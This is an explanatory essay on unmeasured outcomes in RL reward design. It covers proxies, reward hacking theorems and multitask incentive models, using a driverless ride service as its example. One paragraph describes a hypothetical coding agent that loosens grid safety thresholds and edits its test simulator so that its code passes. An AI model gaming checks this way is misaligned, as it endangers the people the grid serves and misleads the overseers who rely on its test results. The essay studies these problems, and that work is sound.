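# Unmeasured outcomes in reward design

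## What reward is, and how an outcome can go unmeasured

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behavior to increase the total of later rewards. Engineers have used this method to play Go and poker, cool data centers and fine-tune language models. Each time, someone first had to choose the scoring rule, a task called reward design.

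Reward design is difficult partly because people care about things the reward cannot register. An outcome is any result of a system's behavior that some affected person values or dislikes, and it is unmeasured if nothing available to the reward registers it. For example, a driverless car can record its speed, its position and any impact, but it has no instrument for the fear of a passenger who thinks the car has failed to notice the traffic stopping ahead. That fear is an unmeasured outcome, even though the passenger is certain of it. Researchers disagree about what a designer should do with such gaps. Some look for a measurable stand-in, while others ask people or other models to judge the behavior. Others keep the incomplete reward but restrain the system's pursuit of it, and some would teach the system by other means.

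### Learning from a score

An automated ride service gives a concrete case. A company runs driverless cars; a passenger books a ride, and a car comes, drives to the destination and lets the passenger out. Software decides perhaps ten times a second how to steer, accelerate and brake. One ride from start to finish, with every situation the car met and every action it took, is a trajectory. The rule that gives a number to each step of the trajectory is the reward function, and the sum of those numbers is the return. W. Bradley Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has written much of the work on how designers choose such rules, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return as

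G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where τ is the trajectory, sₜ the situation at step t, aₜ the action the car takes there, and R the reward function. Traffic and weather vary, so the same way of driving (the policy) leads to different rides on different days. The algorithm therefore works toward the highest expected return, the average over all the rides a policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

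Training runs in a loop. The car drives some rides under its current policy, then the algorithm adds up the rewards, estimates which changes to the policy would raise them, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Suppose the reward is 10 on arrival and nothing otherwise. A ride on which the passenger read a newspaper and a ride on which she gripped the door handle both receive 10, so further training on those rewards won't teach the car to favor the calmer ride.

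A camera in the cabin would not change this by itself. The designer could give the policy the picture as another input, and the car might then drive differently when a passenger looks frightened. But unless the reward function also uses the picture, training won't teach the car to drive the way the passenger would like. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that most research presumes a meaningful reward is available at every moment. He also observes that a person usually programs the reward as a function of the system's observations and actions, and a reward programmed this way can only score what the observations contain.

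Many algorithms also discount rewards, counting them for less the further ahead they lie. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes discounting as the mathematically simplest way to handle tasks that may go on without limit. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead for a hundredth, so arrival at the end of a twenty-minute ride would count for practically nothing. Because a ride ends, its rewards can be added up without discounting, which avoids this problem.

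A learning signal is any information that changes a system's behavior in training. Reward is one kind, and recordings of skilled human drivers, which a car can learn to copy, are another.

### When a reward function is aligned

Textbooks on reinforcement learning rest on the reward hypothesis, the claim that one can think of any goal as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. As Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the hypothesis doesn't help designers find the right rewards. To do that, a designer needs a standard for what makes a reward right.

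In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox proposes a definition of alignment based on ranking. Any reward function ranks trajectories from highest return to lowest, and the definition assumes that people have an order of preference too. A reward function is aligned when its expected return ranks the possible results as the people affected would, whether those results are certain or gambles.

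Knox's example has three rides in it. On one the car reaches the destination safely, on another it stays parked, and on the third it crashes. Everyone ranks them in that order. Let the returns be 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash, and the reward function ranks them in that order as well. Now consider a car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once. Its expected return is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

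which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A person who would sooner stay at home than accept one chance in ten of a crash ranks the two the other way, and for that person the reward function is misaligned. A designer who had checked only the three certain results would have found nothing wrong.

These returns also set a break-even crash risk of one in six, below which driving beats idling. Knox and colleagues used such break-even points, among other tests, to find faults in published driving rewards. Here the repair is easy. If passengers and neighbors would tolerate at most one crash in 10,000 rides, the designer solves 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × c = 0 and gets a crash return c of −99,990. This repair is possible because the car can detect a crash, so the reward function has a crash term whose weight the designer can raise. The same repair would not work for a passenger's fear, because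 the reward function has no term for it.

Recent experiments on reward design mostly concern the weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that must land between two flags. After every change, six of them saw a score for how well the return's ranking of sample landings agreed with an expert's. The other five saw only the returns. Craft trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials, against 20% for the second group. The difference was statistically significant, though the sample was small and the standard errors were close to 20 points for each group. A footnote states the assumption that the eight given features are enough to represent the objective. If the expert had cared about something outside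 those eight, the participants could not have added it by tuning the weights.

Even when every outcome is measured, a reward may be unable to express what a designer wants. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) proved that some rankings of trajectories can't be expressed by any reward function that looks only at the present step. For example, a passenger might forgive one hard stop but not two, but such a reward function must penalize both stops or neither. Because the car measures every hard stop, a designer can solve this by adding a running count of them to the recorded situation, which would be impossible if no instrument registered the stops.

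### Comfort, progress and the law

Knox and colleagues tried to write reward terms for three things that clearly matter for a driverless car, and had trouble with each.

Knox and colleagues give passenger experience as an example of an outcome that can go unmeasured. They describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like, leaving the passenger briefly unsure whether the driver has seen the hazard. The driver has seen it and stops safely, so collision records would not capture the unpleasant ride. The company could ask for a rating after each trip, but self-reports are biased and passengers may tire of the surveys. It could instead track whether the passenger books again. Knox and colleagues think this may be the better guide, since behavior is often more reliable evidence than people's predictions of what they will do. Neither method settles exactly what the company should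 measure, and they concede that the concept of passenger experience is underdefined.

Progress to the destination is far easier to measure, since the car tracks its own location, but the car cannot measure how much that progress is worth to the passenger. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered so far, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Suppose one service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Expected progress is one half for both, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have the cancellations for their own commutes, and it is hard to imagine a commuter who would not. The value of a drop-off point also depends on what the passenger plans to do there. If the car stops a mile short of a drugstore, a passenger who needs urgent medicine loses far more than one who wants a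 snack, and the car cannot detect which one it is carrying.

Obeying the law is hard to include in a reward partly because violations have consequences in different units. A violation may lead to a fine, hours with the police and the courts, or in a bad case jail time, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Penalties on the offender also leave out the harm to everyone else. If the designer adds that harm, the collision term may already include some of it, and the reward would then count it twice. Money might serve as a common unit. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how many outcomes already have a price; the US Department of Transportation, for instance, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Even with a price, the designer still needs a way to detect the event it applies to.

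### Why an outcome goes unmeasured

An outcome can go unmeasured for different reasons, and the reason affects what a designer can do about it. The simplest is a missing sensor. For example, a car without a microphone in the cabin does not detect a rattling door. The company can usually solve this by buying a sensor, but that does not always help during training. If the car learns in a simulator, there is no passenger to rate the ride. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) lists this as a common problem in reward design, where a quantity may be measurable in principle but not observable during training.

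Some outcomes arrive after training has finished. It can take months to find out whether a driving style wears out the brakes early, and years to find out whether cheap automated rides leave a town with fewer buses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that what feels good in the short run often works against human wellbeing in the long run. A system meant to serve wellbeing therefore needs a long horizon, which leaves its makers few chances to test and correct it.

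Fear, boredom and feeling respected are mental states. An instrument can detect signs of them, such as a raised heart rate or a low rating, but those signs can have other causes. For example, a passenger's heart may be racing because she is late for a job interview.

People outside the car also have a stake in a ride. Knox and colleagues include other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and the public body that maintains the road. The harm to each may be slight, such as a cyclist having to brake or a resident being woken by a passing car, and the company has no way to hear of it. Including these people also complicates the definition of alignment, because someone has to decide how much each person's rankings should count, and Knox and colleagues expect the answer to vary by region.

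Some outcomes are harder to measure because they depend on what would otherwise have happened. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues relay the criticism that this figure leaves out how severe the averted outcome would have been. A takeover that prevented a death and one that prevented a scraped bumper each add one to the count. Better sensors do not help much, because the averted outcome never happened and a simulation can at best estimate it.

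Finally, an outcome may go unmeasured because nobody has defined it clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues list happiness, good judgment, meaningful experiences and human autonomy as values that are hard to define and measure. An engineer cannot build a gauge without knowing what it should measure. An outcome can also go unmeasured for several of these reasons at once. Passenger experience, for example, is in the mind and poorly defined, and some of it (whether the passenger comes to dread the daily ride) only appears later.

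### Omitted, visible to people, visible to no one in time

When a designer has to decide what to do about an unmeasured outcome, why it went unmeasured often matters less than who could have known about it and when. It helps to distinguish three cases.

An omitted outcome is one that the designer could have measured but left out of the reward function. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that may learn to accelerate and brake harshly because its reward includes progress but not passenger experience. Any accelerometer can measure this harshness. Suppose the reward deducts 0.1 points per minute and a harsh ride arrives two minutes sooner than a smooth one. The harsh ride then earns 0.2 points more, so training makes harsh driving more likely. Once someone notices, the designer can add a term for harshness.

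An outcome may also be visible to people but not to the system. The passenger knows that she was afraid, and a friend in the next seat could probably tell. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute part of the difficulty of reward design to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task. People can often recognize a good ride without being able to write down what makes it good. The information exists, but how hard it is to collect and how reliable it is remain open questions.

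In the remaining case, no one can observe the outcome while the system is learning. For example, cheap rides may slowly draw people away from the buses until the town cancels a route, but neither the passengers nor the company's engineers can see this during the cars' training. People asked for their judgment can only forecast the outcome, and their forecast may be wrong in the same direction as the designer's. An outcome can move from one case to another. A new sensor can let the reward use something that only passengers could perceive before, and the company may have records of how this year's fleet affected the buses by the time it trains the next one. Those records would still come too late to prevent large or permanent harm from the first fleet.

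In both cases of unmeasured outcome, designers commonly fall back on a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the outcome. Repeat bookings could be the proxy for passenger experience. They may track it well in ordinary taxis, where drivers vary in manner and people return to the services they liked. A trained system might find other ways to bring passengers back, such as making the rival service hard to find in the app, and a repeat booking would then be weaker evidence of a good experience. The proxy has a stable link to the outcome if a given reading predicts the outcome equally well whatever behavior produced the reading. Without that link, the system can overoptimize, meaning it keeps pursuing the proxy after the outcome starts to get worse.

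### The problem as Knox stated it

Most of Knox's lecture is about errors that a designer can find and fix, such as badly chosen weights or rewards for looking busy. Near the end, Knox briefly lists work still to do, including work on reward that "cannot be practically aligned" because the learning system cannot measure some valued outcomes. The lecture closes with an agenda for AI safety: find out where reward design can cause dangerous misalignment, fix the misalignment if possible, and otherwise identify where people should not use reward design.

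An aligned reward function for the ride service may well exist in principle. It would take the passenger's actual fear, the cyclist's annoyance and the fate of the bus route as inputs and weight each properly. But nobody can compute it during training. So a proof that reward can express some set of preferences does not answer Knox's question, which is about what a designer can practically build with the available measurements.

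Later work by Shi and Knox starts from a more hopeful assumption. They describe a procedure for turning a plain description of a task into a finished reward function. They grant that objectives such as passenger discomfort are typically not directly measurable, but assume that some set of measurable quantities captures each objective well enough. Where none does, they suggest that the designer consider redefining the objective. This is sound advice for a vague objective, since breaking "a good ride" into parts may reveal some that a sensor can measure. If the objective is clear but can't be measured, redefining it lets the procedure continue, but passengers still care about the original objective.

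## What follows in theory when a valued outcome is left out

Suppose the ride service has a clear objective, calm passengers, and no instrument for calm. A short proof sets a limit on every reward function the company could write. Take two rides that match in every reading. The car followed the same route at the same speeds, braked at the same moments and logged the same numbers throughout. On one ride the passenger was calm, and on the other she was frightened. Write o(τ) for everything the instruments recorded on trajectory τ. A reward function that works from the readings gives each ride a return

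G(τ) = f(o(τ))

where f is whatever rule the designer chose. The two rides have the same o(τ), so they have the same G(τ). An aligned reward function would have to give the calm ride the higher return, and no choice of f does that.

The proof holds for any f, including a sum of hand-written terms, a neural network that processes the whole ride at once, and a rule that uses a complete record of earlier rides. The two rides can receive different scores only if at least one reading differs between them. Likewise, two ways of driving that produce the same readings equally often have the same expected return.

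A tie is a fairly mild failure, since training on those readings favors neither the calm ride nor the frightening one. A reversal, in which the more frightening ride earns the higher return, is more serious. Whether a reversal can happen depends on how the readings relate to the outcome.

### When a proxy still ranks policies correctly

Training compares policies by their average returns, and a proxy can get the averages right even though it cannot tell every pair of rides apart. Let h be 1 if the passenger was calm and 0 if not. If the link between reading and calm is stable, the expected value of h given a reading o is the same number g(o) under every policy. Suppose the designer pays the car g(o) at the end of each ride. Under policy π the expected return is

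E_π[g(o)] = Σₒ P_π(o) · E_π[h | o] = E_π[h]

The first step uses the stable link to replace g(o) with the expected calm under π. The second uses the rule that group averages, weighted by group size, give the overall average. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one with the most calm rides. Two rides with identical readings still get identical returns even when they differ in calm, but those errors cancel in the average. If passengers also care about arriving on time, h can stand for the whole value of the ride and the algebra does not change.

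Such a reward function correctly ranks every gamble that the car can bring about through its driving. It would still misrank some hypothetical gambles that the car can't bring about, such as a choice between a guaranteed calm ride and a guaranteed frightening ride that is otherwise identical.

Some invented numbers show what the condition is worth. The company classes a ride as smooth if the deceleration never passes a set limit. In its records, 90% of smooth rides and 30% of rough ones left the passenger calm. At present 60% of rides are smooth, so the share of calm rides is

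0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

The company rewards smoothness, and training raises the share of smooth rides to 95%. If the link is stable, the share of calm rides should rise to

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.015 = 0.87

But the old records came from drivers who rode smoothly because they looked far ahead and slowed early. The trained car may have found another way to stay under the limit, which is to hold its speed until the last moment and then brake just short of the threshold. Passengers find this alarming, and now only 50% of smooth rides are calm. The share of calm rides is then

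0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.475 + 0.015 = 0.49

The company wanted to improve on 66% but ended at 49%, while its own estimate, computed from the smoothness readings, is 87%. Training would still have helped if the link between smoothness and calm had weakened less. The share of smooth rides that were calm could have fallen from 90% to about 68% before the trained car did worse than the old one. A designer who cannot show that the link is stable might still be able to show that it will not weaken that much.

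The link between the reading and calm also depends on how detailed the reading is. The coarse label "smooth" covers both early and late braking, but a full log of speeds would distinguish them, and the link between that log and calm may well be the same under both policies.

Shi and Knox give a similar condition. They say a set of measurable variables "captures" an objective if some operation on samples of those variables approximates the objective well enough, but they don't specify which policies the samples come from. If the samples must cover every policy that training might reach, the definition amounts to an approximate stable link. If they cover only the policies already on record, the smoothness reading would satisfy the definition, and the company would get its 49%.

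It is hard to guarantee that leaving out a valued outcome is safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to her. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the true order of any two selections of rooms, and leaving out the kitchen looks safe.

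The omission stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic every day, which scores 1 by the proxy and is worth 1. Another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth, which scores 0.9 and is worth 1.8. The proxy ranks the attic-only policy higher even though it is worth less. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomize, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible by the proxy doesn't help. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and carries some information.

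Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy fails if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never produce. Whether the reversal matters depends on which way training moves the system, and their theorem places no condition on that.

### Trading away what the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect that training will move in the wrong direction. In its model, the outcomes included in the reward compete for resources with the outcomes left out.

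In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, and people's utility U is a continuous function that increases with each attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also increases with each attribute, so raising any attribute brings the state closer to the limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

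Theorem 1 is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be a poor one. For example, if the worst a passenger can feel is mild boredom, reducing her calm to its floor does her little harm.

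Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every utility level u, however low, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u and any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, full optimization is guaranteed to reduce utility to u or below if the minimum value of a missing attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can increase as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

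The proof that compactness leads to loss uses the same trade. Because the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state the robot can lower a missing attribute and raise a rewarded one, as long as the floor allows it. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can therefore ends in a state worth less than u. The proof does not depend on how the robot learns, so a better learning algorithm would not prevent the loss.

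Compactness is awkward to check, but Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the room that the increase takes up. The set is compact if three conditions hold: as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero; U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute; and every increase takes up at least some minimum amount of room. The first condition means roughly that the more people have of something, the less a further unit is worth to them compared with what it displaces.

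A two-attribute version makes this concrete. Let a be the speed of the ride service and b the calm of its passengers, on scales where zero is an ordinary day, and let

U = 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, with a + b ≤ 0

The sensitivity of a is e⁻ᵃ, which falls toward zero as a grows, and the same is true of b, so Proposition 1 applies. The company starts with slow, very calm rides at (−1, 1), where utility is −1.09, and it rewards only speed. Training first improves the service, as the company hoped, by moving it to (0, 0), where utility is 0, the highest value that the constraint allows. But training continues because speed can still rise, and utility falls back to −1.09 at (1, −1) and then to −18.1 at (3, −3). The reward increases at every step, so the company cannot tell from the speed readings when the service started to get worse.

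### How much rests on the assumptions

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee wrote that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader might think more was happening than really was. The same referee paraphrased Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology: moving the world ever further does unlimited damage unless there is a way to move it ever further without unlimited damage. This is a fair comment on the mathematics, but the theorem is still useful to a designer because each assumption corresponds to a fact about the setting that someone could check.

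One such fact is the rate at which people would exchange one outcome for another. If the utility above is replaced with U = a + b under the same constraint, the state (100, −100) is worth 0, the same as (0, 0), and a company that rewards only speed can keep trading calm for speed forever without lowering utility. The set of acceptable states is then unbounded, so it is not compact and Theorem 2 does not apply. Few passengers would accept unlimited fear in exchange for unlimited speed, so the assumption of falling sensitivity seems reasonable here. It might fail for outcomes that people treat as interchangeable, such as two kinds of cost in dollars.

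The outcome also depends on the floor, the lowest level calm can reach. If passengers can end the ride whenever they like, calm may never fall below −0.5. Training then stops at (0.5, −0.5), where utility is −0.26, short of the best value but far better than the initial −1.09. From this starting point, the incomplete reward leaves people worse off than no training only if the floor is below −1. The phrase "arbitrarily low utility" in the paper's abstract therefore describes worlds in which the missing attribute can become arbitrarily bad. With a firm floor, the same reasoning may predict a modest loss or even a gain.

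In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the shape of the constraint limits how much utility can be lost. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, and utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. The loss is small, and it cannot grow without limit because pushing diversity below zero increases the sum of squares, which leaves less room for revenue and engagement. Strictly speaking, this breaks the model's assumption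 that the constraint function C rises with every attribute.

That assumption also rules out cases where two outcomes support each other. A car that leaves a longer gap to the vehicle ahead has fewer collisions and frightens its passengers less, so a reward for avoiding collisions would also make passengers calmer. In the model this can happen only while there is slack, because once the constraint binds, less of one attribute always makes room for more of another. To judge whether an omission is dangerous, a designer needs to find out whether the missing outcome competes with the rewarded ones or improves along with them.

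Other referees questioned whether the model resembles real systems. One called it unjustified to assume that people always want more of every attribute. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences, since people may rank some options only partially when tasks are broad. This referee also objected that the model assumes an agent with general capabilities, which no system had at the time. In practice, the referee argued, engineers build a system for one task and test it until it performs acceptably. A third thought the proposed remedies, which include having the robot leave the missing attributes unchanged, require knowledge that a designer would not have.

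The objection about general agents has become weaker since 2020. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the running example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The case is hypothetical, but it has the same structure as the smooth rides example. The number of outages indicated the grid's health as long as nobody changed the thresholds to reduce that number.

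Anyone could repair this reward once the fault came to light. Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify in advance to exclude all such faults. They derive a lower bound on the information, in bits, that a fixed reward must contain about what people want if a highly capable system is to pursue it safely:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, ε)

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular course of events it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face. If some courses of events are easier to reach than others, p is the highest such chance. The threshold v is the lowest value that counts as safe, and ε is roughly the value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. The factor 1/p enters because the safe course of events the designer specified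 may be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. With p at one in a million, v at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single course of events might take terabytes and that a designer would need millions or billions of them. They also assume that the system can infer nothing about the value of one course of events from the value of another, so learning that one blackout was bad would give it no reason to expect the next to be bad. They then relax this assumption by letting the system generalize perfectly within clusters of similar events but not at all between clusters, and argue that the bound could still be very large. Their argument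 does not establish how well real systems generalize between clusters. In their model, the true value depends only on what the system can observe, so the difficulty is not due to a missing instrument and would remain even if the system observed everything.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had already studied the same problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid for test scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not measure.

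In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α for each unit of measured performance. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other. The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²). It equals 1 if the worker does not mind risk.

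If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 for such a worker, the formula reduces to α = 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks do not interact (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 1, the full value of the measured work. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the rate drops to 0.5. If C₁₂ is −0.5, so that doing one task makes the other easier, the rate rises to 1.5, because the bonus now encourages the unmeasured work too. If the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, a C₁₂ of 0.5 gives a rate of −0.5, and the employer should penalize measured performance. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost.

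Holmstrom and Milgrom then prove that the best bonus can be exactly zero. Their example is a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worthless to her. Suppose the contractor is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them. A week's work is worth $100 × √(hours on care × hours on speed). The owner asks for 20 hours of each and gets work worth $2,000. If she then adds a bonus for speed, an hour of care tires the contractor as much as an hour of speed but pays less, so he moves every hour to speed. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 50 hours, the work is worth $100 × √(0 × 50), which is zero. Any positive bonus, however small, has this effect. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't dislike risk and the owner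 can measure speed perfectly.

Two assumptions produce this stark conclusion. The first is that the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the contractor has no reason to spend even an hour on care once speed pays more. The second is that he does some work even without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that earlier models set unpaid effort to zero because its level made no difference when there was only one task. With two tasks it matters a great deal, because all care comes from unpaid effort.

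The assumption about unpaid effort limits what the result implies for a trained system. A car that learns to drive entirely from reward has no equivalent of the contractor's willing 40 hours, so if the reward for progress is zero, it does not learn to drive. Weakening a measured incentive makes more sense for a car that has already learned to drive considerately from another source, such as recordings of skilled drivers, because a strong reward for progress could then train that behavior away.

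Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. The ride service could reward one program for choosing fast routes and have a separate program, trained without that reward, handle the braking. This works only to the extent that the tasks are separable. If the route program learns to choose roads where the braking program has to stop hard, the two tasks interfere again.

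### Contracts with gaps in them

People often sign contracts that omit important outcomes, and most of those contracts do not end in disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose that designers of reward functions can learn from the reasons. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody thinks of every circumstance, drafting is expensive, or a court could not verify whether a clause had been met. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these reasons to one in reward design. For instance, unforeseen circumstances correspond to side effects the designer did not think of, and planned renegotiation corresponds to planned revision of the reward.

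The closest match to an unmeasured outcome is a contract clause that a court cannot verify. A contract might promise a passenger a ride without fear, but if no one can establish afterward whether she was afraid, the promise has no effect on what the driver earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such clauses to a learning problem that no known technique can solve. The comparison is somewhat loose when an outcome is unmeasured because the instrument is missing, since better learning techniques would not supply the measurement.

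Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that law, custom and shared expectations supply terms that a contract leaves out. A contractor who has agreed to move some boxes will walk around a vase in his way, even though the agreement does not mention it, because he knows that the owner, the neighbors and a court would all blame him for breaking it. Incomplete instructions often work well between people because of this shared background. The readings in a reward function come without it, which is a reason not to expect the same from a system that learns only from its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on systems that could work out the implied terms as people do.

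Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to trained AI systems. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The evaluation influences the system's behavior with weight λ and the designer's true objective with weight 1 − λ, so the system may have absorbed some of what the designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the system puts no more effort into the unevaluated dimensions than the designer would choose, and in the standard case strictly less. The total value is always below the best attainable. They conclude that reward hacking is structural and that no choice of training method removes it.

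The proof establishes that there is a loss, but not that it is large. In a simple example, there are two equally valuable dimensions, and the evaluation covers only one, which it weights correctly. Quality in each dimension is the square root of effort, and λ is one half. The designer would divide effort equally, but the system puts 80% into the evaluated dimension and 20% into the other, which lowers total quality from 1.41 to 1.34, or about 5%. With λ at 0.9, the system puts 99% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, and the loss is about 23%. Because the budget is fixed and each dimension responds only to its own effort, the model also excludes complements. If checking facts for the evaluated dimension also made an answer clearer in an unevaluated one, the loss could shrink or disappear. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation,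 which would at least indicate whether its loss is nearer 5% or 23%.

### Tasks that step-by-step reward cannot express

Even when the instruments record everything, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, cannot express some tasks. For example, a passenger may forgive one hard stop but not two, so the penalty for a stop depends on whether there was an earlier one. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that such inexpressible tasks exist whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

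In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but zigzagging between the two is not. Suppose some reward made both acceptable policies optimal. Then stepping north and stepping east would both be optimal actions at every square. A policy that takes an optimal action at every square is itself optimal, so the zigzag would be optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore rank both acceptable policies above the zigzag. This happens because the current situation does not include the robot's last move. Adding that move solves the problem, as adding the running count of hard stops did.

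Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists for a given task in a finite environment. It writes the requirements as linear inequalities and either solves them to produce a reward function or shows that they have no solution. The researchers ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, using small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore also occurs outside specially constructed examples.

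Such an algorithm gives no warning about an unmeasured outcome. It takes a description of the possible situations and a statement of which policies or trajectories are better. If the company describes situations by its instrument readings, the calm ride and a frightening ride with the same readings count as the same trajectory, so the company cannot enter a preference between them. The algorithm may then find a reward that perfectly matches every preference the company could state.

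Richer ways of stating objectives run into the same difficulty. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of them, including reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, whose formulas use terms such as "always" and "until". They find that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques, and that several can each state an objective that the others cannot. A designer could use several of them for the passenger who forgives one hard stop. A formula requiring that the passenger never be frightened twice is just as easy to write, but a computer can evaluate it only if the log records when she was frightened.

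## First view: find a measurable proxy for the outcome

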